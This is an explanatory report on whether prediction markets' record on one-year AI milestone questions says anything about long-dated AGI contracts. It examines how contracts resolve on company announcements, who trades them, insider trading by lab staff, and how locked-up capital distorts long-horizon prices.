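# Whether accuracy on one-year AI questions carries over to long-dated AGI contracts

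## What are AGI contracts, and why would a record on shorter questions say anything about them?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election, an interest-rate decision or the release of a new AI model. A forecasting platform collects probabilities for the same sort of event without trading and scores each forecaster afterwards. Both now carry many questions about AI, most of them short-term, such as whether a laboratory will release a certain model before June or how high the best system will score on a benchmark (a standard test) by the end of the year. A market or question about a specific AI event that resolves within about a year is called a milestone market.

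The same sites also quote prices on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across the full range of mental work. An AGI contract is a market or forecasting question on whether someone will reach AGI, or announce it, by a stated date. A forecast's horizon is the time until its question resolves, which can be years or decades for AGI contracts. The Information, a technology news site, suggested that such bets "may hold clues" to when people who follow AI closely expect AGI.

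Nobody can yet check the prices of long-dated AGI contracts against events. Milestone markets have a growing record, so people may use it to judge the long-dated prices too. Transfer is the degree to which accuracy on milestone markets is evidence of accuracy on AGI contracts. The degree of transfer depends first on what AGI contracts are and what must happen for them to pay out.

### A contract that pays one dollar

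AGI contracts are usually binary, with a Yes side and a No side. Kalshi, a US exchange, described the payout in a 2022 filing for a contract on student-debt forgiveness: holders of Yes receive a fixed amount per contract if the event happens, and holders of No receive it if the event does not happen. The fixed amount is normally a dollar. Kalshi's terms for a milestone market on the release of an AI model set the settlement value at $1.00 and name the company itself as the source for the outcome. Under those terms, the contract expires early if the event occurs, so a Yes buyer can collect before the deadline, while a No buyer has to wait for the deadline or sell the position.

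In May 2026, Yes cost 14 cents on *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* at Polymarket, the other large real-money exchange. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects to get back 20 cents on average, and buys Yes. A trader who puts it at 5% values No at 95 cents, and buys that instead for about 86 cents. Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects to gain *p* − *c* on average by buying Yes at price *c*. Purchases of Yes push its price up and purchases of No push it down, until the money on the two sides balances. Traders and journalists then read a price of 14 cents as a 14% chance.

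Reading a contract's price as a probability is a convention, and a fairly good one for a contract with a month to run. But the market price balances the money on each side, so a trader with a large account moves it more than fifty traders with small ones. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices make small errors unprofitable to correct. And a No buyer who ties up 86 cents for five years gives up the interest on it, which can keep the price away from the probability even if every trader agrees on the odds.

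Kalshi and Polymarket both take real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and swaps, oversees Kalshi, while Polymarket started on a blockchain. Manifold uses play money, so a bad trader loses only points and some reputation. Any user can open a market there, and its creator usually resolves it. Metaculus has no trading. Users enter a probability, or a spread of probabilities over possible dates, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores each user when the question resolves. Traders on a real-money exchange can profit by finding mistakes, while Metaculus relies on pride, curiosity and sometimes prizes to motivate its users. But a Metaculus user with a view about 2045 can state it today without putting up money or finding someone to take the other side. In this report, "price" also covers the Metaculus community forecast.

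### What it means for such prices to be accurate

Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match the frequency with which the forecasted events happen. If a market is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it priced near 70 cents happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

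A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have a worse Brier score than one who is not. Suppose seven of ten questions on model releases end in Yes. Forecaster A answers 70% to all ten, which is perfectly calibrated, and gets a Brier score of (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Forecaster B answers 90% on the seven releases that happened and 20% on the three that did not. B is slightly underconfident, but scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.019 by giving much higher probabilities to the releases that happened than to those that did not.

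A little algebra shows what else goes into the number. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score over many such events is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The squared gap between the forecast *q* and the true chance *p* is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance, which is why the score rewards honest answers. The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and under 0.05 for an event that is 95% certain. A low Brier score on milestone markets may therefore partly reflect easy questions, since many markets are about whether something dramatic will happen by the end of the month, and such events are usually unlikely.

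AGI contracts offer very little to score. A contract priced at 71% will eventually get a Brier score of either 0.08 or 0.50, and neither score would show whether 71% was a sensible price. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions at similar prices. The AGI contracts that have resolved so far had close deadlines. For example, Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved No the day after OpenAI released that model in August 2025. Many such results would provide a record on AGI as a subject, but only at the short horizon of a milestone market.

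### What AGI contracts pay on

Several of the best-known AGI contracts pay out based on what a company says. The clearest example is Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, which Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that carries Kalshi's markets, lists as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The rule begins "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and the outcome is "verified from OpenAI". OpenAI is therefore both the company that makes the claim and the only authority on whether it was made, and there is no test for the system to pass. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists the contract, under the date 5 January 2024, with a title that describes the rule more accurately: "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

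Kalshi also has a broader and much more carefully drafted contract, listed on Solflare as *When will any company achieve AGI?* It pays out if any public or private company "officially announces" that it has achieved AGI. The announcement "must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. A private company qualifies if at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its financing or corporate profile. A great many start-ups meet that requirement, and any of them could settle the contract with one press release.

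Polymarket settles its contract on an OpenAI announcement differently, through the "optimistic oracle" of UMA, a blockchain protocol, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page on a site that tracks contract rules. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the proposal stands unless another person posts a bond to dispute it. If that happens, holders of UMA's token vote. ClearMarket classifies the contract as "multiple sources, no tie-break". If newspapers disagreed about whether OpenAI had announced AGI, nothing in this arrangement would rank one above another.

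On Manifold, much depends on who wrote the question. The creator of *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI* adopted the definition in OpenAI's charter and promised to judge the "hint" part subjectively, while staying out of the trading to avoid a conflict of interest. Metaculus is the main site for questions based on capability tests. Its long-running question on the first general AI system requires more than a company's claim. One system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which expert judges try to tell it from a person), assemble a scale-model car from written instructions, and reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems.

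The wording makes a visible difference to the prices.

| Event that pays | Exchange | Deadline | Price of Yes | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2027 | 15% | April 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2028 | 26% | April 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2030 | 44% | April 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | before 2027 | 12% | June 2026 |
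| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2029 | 64% | June 2026 |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2030 | 71% | June 2026 |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2031 | 73% | June 2026 |

Kalshi's two contracts with a deadline at the end of 2029 stood 27 percentage points apart. Part of the gap may reflect the two months between the quotations, or the chance that one of OpenAI's rivals reaches AGI first. But the broader contract also counts claims by any company that would benefit from announcing AGI, so its price rises with the number of companies that might do so. Manifold's play-money traders were more conservative when asked about AGI itself. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that they thought AGI was equally likely to arise before or after 2036. The comparison is loose because the date and the crowd differ as well as the wording. Still, a reader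 who saw only the headline "AGI before 2030: 71%" would expect AGI sooner than one who saw only Manifold's estimate.

The last three rows of the table also imply an oddly steep fall in the yearly chance of an announcement. The price for the period up to the end of 2028 works out at roughly 34% a year. These prices leave a 36% chance that no company announces AGI before 2029, with seven points for an announcement during 2029 and two for one during 2030. If there is no announcement before 2029, the chance of one that year is therefore 7/36, or about 19%. If there is still none before 2030, the chance for that year is 2/29, or about 7%. Some decline makes sense, since a long wait is a sign that AGI is hard to achieve or that companies have tired of the word. But a fall from 34% to 7% in so short a time may only mean that few people bother to correct the price of the most distant contract.

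### The "AGI era" remarks of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came close to triggering these contracts. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said of whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

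Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, which a contract holder would have wanted to know. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting a report in The New Stack).

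Kalshi's OpenAI contract requires an announcement by OpenAI. At the company's own press briefing, its president expressed a personal belief that OpenAI has "reached" AGI, which was followed by a refusal to make that belief official. No is the better reading, but a Yes holder could have disputed it because the rule, as Solflare gives it, does not define "announces". The any-company contract is harder to trigger. The phrase "AGI era" does not state that a company has achieved anything. The president's statement does use one of the four permitted verbs, "reached", so the only ground for rejecting it is the word "officially". Manifold's market on GPT-5 had a looser rule that accepted "statements from key executives". If someone had written the same question about Astra, its creator might well have had to resolve it Yes.

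Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that in a post on X that weekend, Huang credited Astra with achieving AGI. This doesn't count under the any-company rule, because a company has to make the claim about itself. A remark Huang made on an Nvidia earnings call is harder to classify. According to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*, a summary on a news aggregator, Huang said that Nvidia itself had "achieved AGI", and almost at once called the milestone "senseless". Nvidia is a public company, the call was a formal occasion, and "achieved" is on the list of verbs, but the rule leaves open whether a chief executive's aside is an official announcement.

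Axios, Roytburg and Information Age (the magazine of the Australian Computer Society) reported on the Astra episode, but none of them mentioned an AGI contract that paid out or was disputed because of Brockman's remarks. That is what one would expect from the wording of Kalshi's rules.

Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and Brockman called the benchmark "saturated". But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said publicly that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there was no single test for AGI and probably never would be. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that what counts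 as economically valuable depends on many things besides the system, including labour markets and institutions. Roytburg described a ten-point list by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, with items such as mastering a new video game within hours. By that kind of standard, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

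An announcement can therefore come years before a system that would satisfy Marcus and Brundage, long after one, or never. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and a company that takes this view may pass any test of AGI without announcing it. But Walsh noted that OpenAI also has a reason to announce AGI, because it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A trader in the OpenAI contract has to weigh these motives, so knowing how fast the models are improving helps only partly.

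The episode also shows how a contract can change over a long horizon even if its text stays the same. When Kalshi listed its OpenAI contract in January 2024, attaining AGI was a defined event for OpenAI. The company's description of its structure, which the creator of Manifold's "hint" market copied into the rules, made the board responsible for determining when OpenAI had attained AGI, and the agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to that determination. A trader in early 2024 was therefore betting on a corporate decision with serious consequences. By September 2026 the same sentence referred to a "spiritual concept". That might make an announcement more likely, because it would have fewer drawbacks for the company, or less likely, because it would achieve less. Either way, traders faced a risk that had little to do with AI, and there is hardly time for such a change to affect a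 market on next month's model release.

### The inference from short questions to long ones

The case for trusting AGI prices on the strength of the milestone record goes as follows.

1. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms have priced many AI milestones that have since resolved.
2. Those prices were accurate, with good calibration and low Brier scores.
3. AGI contracts use the same mechanism and concern the same subject.
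4. Whatever made the milestone prices accurate is therefore at work in AGI contracts too.
5. So the prices of AGI contracts deserve similar trust.

People who make the argument tend to skip from step 3 to step 5, but the argument depends mostly on step 4. That step holds only if the two kinds of contract share the causes of accuracy, and "same mechanism, same subject" only roughly describes what they share.

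How closely the shorter questions match the subject of an AGI contract depends on the contract. Many milestone markets concern something a company does, such as releasing a model, and resolve on the company's own statement. An OpenAI announcement of AGI is much the same type of event. The milestone record may therefore be better evidence about announcement contracts than about a capability question like the one on Metaculus, because skill at predicting what OpenAI will publish applies directly to them. But most people who look up these prices want to know when AGI will exist. They also have to infer that date from the announcement date, and the Astra episode suggests that this inference is weak, so even a perfectly calibrated announcement price could mislead them.

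Markets can correct wrong prices because anyone who spots one can profit by trading against it. This incentive isn't specific to AI. If it explains why milestone markets are accurate, then the record of markets on elections or sport is as relevant to AGI contracts as the record on AI milestones. But the incentive only corrects prices when trading against a mistake pays better than the other uses of a trader's money and time.

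Accuracy might instead carry over because of who trades. Perhaps milestone prices are good because the traders read the technical papers, know how the benchmarks work and follow the companies' habits. That knowledge would also be relevant to AGI, but it would improve the price of an AGI contract only if the same people, or others who know as much, trade that contract. This isn't guaranteed even when both kinds of contract are on the same website.

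Forecasters can take their individual skill from one platform to another. Some do better than others year after year. The best known of these are the superforecasters, who were selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions of about a year or less. If their skill carries over to distant questions, their views on AGI deserve extra weight even where the market price deserves none. A market can also be accurate when hardly any of its traders are, as long as their errors cancel and the best-informed traders bet the most. Evidence that one kind of accuracy carries over is therefore not automatically evidence that another does, and anyone who cites "the forecasters' good record" needs to specify whether they mean the record of the trading rule, a particular crowd or particular people.

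There are four main objections to step 4. The people who trade AGI contracts may not be the ones who made milestone prices accurate. Capital lockup, which ties up a trader's stake until the contract resolves or is sold, may keep a long-dated price away from what traders believe. Some of the milestone markets' accuracy may come from inside information about a company's plans, which helps little with a date in the 2030s. And until AGI contracts start to resolve, their traders get no feedback that would teach them to do better or drive out those who are wrong.

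## Who trades each kind of contract, and what do they know?

If the people who make milestone prices accurate also trade AGI contracts, some of that accuracy should carry over. Trading records show how much money and how many accounts are involved in each kind of contract, but very little about the account owners.

### How much trading AGI contracts attract

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had 504 traders on 11 June 2026, according to Struct, a site that tracks the exchange. They had traded a total of $78,000, or about $155 each. By the same day, traders had traded $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million, more than 100 times the volume of the AGI contract.

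Volumes on Polymarket vary widely within each kind of contract, as a few of Struct's figures show. The total for the expired 2025 version of the AGI contract also comes from Struct.

| Polymarket contract | Kind | Volume | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | AGI | $78,000 | 11 June 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | AGI | $358,000 | after expiry in December 2025 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | milestone | $1,820,000 | 11 June 2026 |
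| Alibaba has the best model at the end of June | milestone | $634,000 | 11 June 2026 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 by 15 June | milestone | $225,000 | 11 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 is the best model on 13 June | milestone | $51,500 | 11 June 2026 |

The AGI contract barely traded in June. Its latest 25 trade entries on Struct covered six days and totaled about $276. They came from ten accounts, two of which made 14 of the entries. Yes traded between 11.5 and 13 cents, so buying at the top of that range and selling at the bottom would have lost more than a tenth of the stake.

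A contract of this size is fairly ordinary, though. Asterisk (2026), a magazine, analyzed the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that might help someone make a decision. Among these, the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000 of trading, about as much as the AGI contract. Some technical milestone markets are much smaller. Struct's *Openai Markets* list of 27 April 2026 appears to show 362 traders for the AGI contract, 1,220 for the market on Anthropic, and only 46 for a market on whether an OpenAI model would score 70% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A milestone record made up of famous releases therefore comes from a much larger crowd than the AGI contract has, but a record made up of benchmark questions may not.

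All of this concerns an AGI contract with less than seven months to run. The evidence on later deadlines is more limited and suggests that even less money is at stake. Volume counts every trade since a market opened, so a contract that changes hands five times counts five times. Open interest, the number or value of contracts outstanding at a given moment, is a better guide to what people have at stake. On one day in 2026, Kalshi AGI contracts had under $2,000 of open interest and no trades.

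A market can also have high volume even when its trades add little information. Volume in the Alibaba market had reached $634,000 by 11 June, when the price of No rounded to 100%. Buying No at 99.8 cents adds almost a dollar of volume per contract but almost no information. In one of the last trades in the 2025 AGI contract, the No side put up $1,750 and the Yes side put up $1.75.

Asterisk compared trading volume with accuracy and found that busier markets were more accurate only among those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets the relationship was not statistically significant. The article suggests that entertaining topics may draw less-informed bettors to busy short markets, or that a few people may be staking thousands of dollars each. If volume matters more as markets get longer, it matters most for the AGI contracts with the most distant deadlines.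 But the analysis used prices from no earlier than 90 days before settlement, so we can only guess whether it applies to a contract for 2030.

The same article gives an example of how wrong prices can be when almost nobody trades. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid-19 that averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, and it resolved Yes. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, but this was one of several big misses.

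### How a few traders can set a price

A small crowd can still produce a good price if the people who know the most also stake the most. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, treat a price as the average of traders' beliefs weighted by money. If trader *i* commits λᵢ dollars and believes the probability is *q*ᵢ, while the true probability is *q*\*, the error in the price is

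*B* = Σ λᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *q*\*) / Σ λᵢ.

Suppose 100 casual traders stake $20 each on an AGI contract and on average put the chance at 30%. Two well-informed traders put it at 12% and stake $9,000 each. The price is then (2,000 × 0.30 + 18,000 × 0.12) / 20,000, or 13.8%, although the traders' average estimate is almost 30%. If the informed pair know just as much but stake only $500 each, the price is 24%.

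The marginal-trader hypothesis in economics holds that most participants have the usual biases, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. Crane and Strumpf tested it on anonymised account records from Kalshi's election markets, covering the month before the US election of November 2024. Users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of the volume, and they earned 1.5% on that volume. People who traded only once lost 55.9%. In the main presidential contracts, they had put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris.

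Crane and Strumpf compared traders' bets with the vote in their home zip codes to see whether they were betting according to their politics. Among people with ten or fewer trades, those in zip codes that were ten percentage points more Republican put about five points more of their money on Republican positions. Among those with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume, the money-weighted link disappeared. Kalshi's prices for the national race had a Brier score of 0.185 over that month, while the best of three poll-based models scored 0.241. These scores come from one election, and several of the contests depended on the same swing in votes.

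Kalshi did worse in the smallest markets. Its contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives drew $236,000 in total, or under $10,000 each, and scored 0.241 against 0.192 for the polling site FiveThirtyEight. The contracts were open for only six days before the election, and Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from a bad week. Still, this is what one would expect if the heavy traders had no reason to trade in them.

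Research on Polymarket also finds that a small minority of accounts does most of the price discovery, the process by which new information gets into a price. Gómez-Cram and colleagues, whose results *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises, analysed the trades of 1.72 million accounts in 210,322 markets. They separated skill from luck with a test that randomises the direction of trades, and found that 3.14% of accounts did most of the price discovery. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a paper on markets about the timing of conflicts, reports that the top 1% of profitable users take 76.5% of the profits. The label "skilled" is noisy, however. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that only 44% of the skilled traders in the Gómez-Cram study remained skilled when the researchers tested them on data that had not been used to identify them.

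These results make it more plausible that 504 traders could price an AGI contract well, because a good price may need only a handful of skilled traders. But the contract may not attract them, because even a trader who knew the right price could not have made much money from it. Struct put its liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, at $9,139 in June 2026. With 3,371 transactions in total, at most a few dozen accounts could have made more than 100 trades each. Crane and Strumpf counted trades across all of Kalshi's election markets, though, so some of the 504 may well be heavy traders who do most of their trading elsewhere on Polymarket.

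If there is no such trader, pricing mistakes can last. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a paper on markets about people's personal goals, cites earlier research on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders and less volume. An enthusiast with a few hundred dollars could have the same effect on an AGI contract.

### Who gains and who loses on Kalshi

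*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who makes money on Kalshi. It uses prices for 46,282 contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025, leaving out any with less than $1,000 of trading. The median contract had $8,982 staked across its two sides, and the median transaction was $35.

Every trade on Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts it. On 7 May 2025, six days before the official figure came out, a taker could buy Yes on US inflation above 0.3% in April for 32 cents, or No for 72 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.04 and paid back exactly $1. The four-cent difference is the spread, which takers pay to trade immediately. Only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was available at 32 cents, after which the price rose to 33 cents.

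Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%, including fees. Before fees, every dollar one trader loses goes to another, but both averages are negative because they weight each contract equally, whatever its price. If a Yes contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, for example, its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, while buyers of No at 95 cents gain about 2%. The average of the two returns is −19%.

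Most of the losses came from cheap contracts. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. This pattern, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, is known as the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced it with a model in which traders disagree moderately and their average belief is about 9% of the way from the truth towards 50%. In that model, traders on average give an event with a true chance of 5% a chance of about 9%.

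The bias is hard to reconcile with the marginal-trader hypothesis. If a skilled minority corrects prices wherever there is enough money to be made, the bias should fade in busy markets. It was somewhat stronger in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but it appeared in every fifth, including the busiest. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that even the larger markets are too small to interest professional investors, that the returns are too risky (the makers' 2.6% return had a standard deviation of 33%), or that nobody had noticed the pattern.

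The bias matters little, though, for reading AGI prices. The regression line for the full sample implies that a contract at 13 cents, the June 2026 price of Yes on an OpenAI announcement before 2027, wins about 11.7% of the time. By the same line, a contract at 71 cents, Kalshi's June price for any company announcing AGI before 2030, wins just under 72% of the time. A difference of one percentage point matters to a trader, but it is trivial compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The larger problem is that Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before each market closed, so their results don't show how wrong a price can be with four years to go.

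### The missing profile of AGI traders

Researchers know a fair amount about who bets on elections. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male, and half were under 30. Crane and Strumpf took the names of 80 bettors in New York's 1900 betting market from newspapers, looked them up in the census, and found that 44% were bankers or brokers. No comparable profile of AGI traders appears to exist. They could be machine-learning engineers, people who buy Yes at 13 cents as they would a lottery ticket, or professionals who sell to those buyers.

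Age and sex would say little about traders' accuracy anyway, since Kalshi's unrepresentative traders priced the presidential race well. A far more useful test would be whether the accounts that trade AGI contracts have made money on milestone markets. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so a researcher could look up how the 504 accounts did on model releases and benchmark scores. A large overlap with the successful accounts, weighted by money, would be direct evidence that accuracy carries over, while a small overlap would mean that other people produced most of the milestone record.

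Overlap would not explain why those accounts succeed. Knowledge of AI is one possible explanation, but some of their owners may have already known the answer.

### Trading on company secrets

In early 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which cites Wired. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* adds that analysts had flagged 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In one episode, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, about four times the total traded on the 2027 AGI contract by June 2026. Bets from 13 new accounts in such a short period are unlikely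 to be luck, though a single well-timed bet from a new account would not prove inside knowledge.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that a Google software engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using the company's confidential business information. The office charged the engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

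Polymarket and Kalshi once "actively courted" people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets add a useful signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi has since become stricter. It fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over trades worth about $4,000, the Associated Press (2026) reported. *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets* (Washenko, 2026) described a further precaution in June. By August the exchange was trying to prove that it polices insider trading, according to *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026). The Information found AI companies scrambling to stop their own staff from betting.

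An insider who buys Yes on a release that is already on the company's calendar makes the price more accurate, and so better informs anyone who reads it. But because this accuracy comes from knowing the schedule, it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of good judgement and expect the same from an AGI contract.

Inside knowledge of this kind covers only the near future. An employee may know a launch date some weeks ahead, or a test score as soon as the test finishes. The 13 accounts acted less than two days before the launch. Nobody has such knowledge about AGI in 2035, because the people who will decide what to build that year have not decided yet, and the experiments that will guide them have not taken place. Insiders also seem to trade most on deadline questions. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* puts 87.5% of documented insider cases on contracts of the form "Will event X occur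 by date Y?" AGI contracts and many milestone markets take that form, but only the milestone markets have a date close enough for someone to know the answer.

### What insiders do to the score

Suppose outsiders alone would give a set of milestone markets an average Brier score of 0.18. In a fifth of the markets, insiders push the price to 95% for the outcome that then occurs, and each of those scores 0.05², or 0.0025. The average for the whole set is

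0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.1445.

The score has improved from 0.18 to about 0.145 without anyone's judgement about AI getting better. Better judgement alone could not match the insiders' part of the record, because even a perfect outsider's score includes the *p*(1 − *p*) that comes from the uncertainty of the question itself. Insiders' scores don't include this term because they already know the outcome.

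The example assumes insiders in one fifth of markets, which is far too high for Polymarket as a whole. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and went quiet after it. Even if each had traded in a different market, they would have traded in under 1% of the 210,322 markets in the study. With insiders in 1% of markets, the score in the example falls only from 0.18 to 0.178. Crypto.news reports that the flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. However, the researchers judged the accounts' activity too concentrated on separate events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy.

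AI markets could be much worse than that average. Hundreds of employees know the date of a model release, while the public has little information. The method also misses any insider who trades through an old account with a varied history. The share of AI milestone markets that insiders have influenced is unknown, and the value of the milestone record depends on it. If Kalshi's new rules work, milestone scores may get slightly worse from 2026 onwards but become a better guide to how well outsiders can forecast.

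Laboratory staff might well price a 2028 AGI contract better than outsiders, because they see unreleased models, orders for computing hardware and research plans that may run for two or three years. But a research plan is much less useful to a trader than a launch date, because the people who wrote it don't know whether it will work. What staff know also improves the price only if they trade on it, and an employee who would risk a job for a sure profit next week has much less reason to do so for a hunch about 2028.

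AGI contracts that pay on a company's announcement also turn into insider markets near the end. Suppose OpenAI decides in October 2029 to announce AGI that December. Lawyers, press officers and senior researchers would know, and trading on that knowledge might push Kalshi's contract for the end of 2029 to 95 cents before the public heard anything. A score based on the contract's closing prices would be excellent, but it would be no evidence about whether 44 cents was a sensible price for Yes in April 2026.

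The distortion in the milestone record is easier to correct, because researchers can separately score the markets that are unlikely to have insiders. They could pick questions that no single company can settle, such as how models already on sale will do on a test that an outside organisation has yet to run. They could also take every price 30 days before resolution, when fewer employees would know the answer. They have to choose markets by who could have known the outcome, because choosing them by whether the price turned out to be right would itself distort the score. In the example, leaving out the fifth of markets with insiders brings the average back from 0.145 to 0.18, and only the 0.18 figure has any bearing on AGI contracts.

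## What does locked-up capital do to a long-dated price?

Even outsiders who judge AI well affect a price only if they trade, and they may not find it worth buying a contract that ties up their money for years, even when its price is plainly wrong. This capital lockup hardly matters in a market on next month's model release, but it can leave an error of 20 percentage points uncorrected on a ten-year AGI contract.

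### When neither side is worth buying

The discount factor, *D*, is what a guaranteed dollar paid at resolution is worth to a trader today. For someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar in three years is worth 1/1.05³, or about 86 cents, and a dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents. We assume for now that money will be equally useful to the trader whether or not AGI arrives.

Suppose this trader puts the chance of an event at *p*, pays no fees, cares only about the average return and means to hold the contract until the deadline. Yes is then worth *pD* today, and No is worth (1 − *p*)*D*. When Yes costs *c*, No costs 1 − *c*, because the two sides together put up the full dollar. The trader therefore buys Yes if

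*c* < *pD*,

and buys No if 1 − *c* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as

*c* > 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The trader does better to stay out at any price between *pD* and 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*. If the trader believes Yes has a 40% chance and the contract has three years to run, these limits are 34.6 and 48.2 cents. In whole cents, the trader buys Yes at 34 or below and buys No once Yes reaches 49. With ten years to run, the trader does nothing between 24 and 64 cents. If Yes is at 60 cents, for example, the trader thinks the price is 20 points too high. No costs 40 cents and pays 60 cents on average, but a 50% gain over ten years is only 4.1% a year, so the trader doesn't buy No.

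The band is 1 − *D* wide whatever the trader believes. The table shows how it grows at a required return of 5%.

| Time to deadline | Band for a belief of 40% | Band for a belief of 2% | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39.8–40.2 cents | 2.0–2.4 cents | 0.4 points |
| 1 year | 38.1–42.9 cents | 1.9–6.7 cents | 5 points |
| 3 years | 34.6–48.2 cents | 1.7–15.3 cents | 16 points |
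| 10 years | 24.6–63.2 cents | 1.2–39.8 cents | 63 points |

The last column comes from pairing two such traders. An optimist who believes *p*₁ and a pessimist who believes *p*₂ can agree on a price only if the amounts they will pay add up to at least a dollar, which requires *p*₁ − *p*₂ to be at least 1/*D* − 1. In a one-month market, a disagreement of half a percentage point is enough. In a ten-year market, someone who puts AGI at 80% and someone who puts it at 20% cannot agree on a price. After about 14 years the required gap passes 100 percentage points, so even someone certain that AGI will arrive and someone certain that it won't could not trade. If both want a return of 10% a year, the gap passes 100 points after a little over seven years.

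Traders don't have to hold a contract until the deadline. Someone who buys at 40 cents and expects the rest of the market to agree with them within six months is making a six-month investment. But they will need a buyer when they want to sell, and they are unlikely to find one for Kalshi's AGI contracts, which barely trade.

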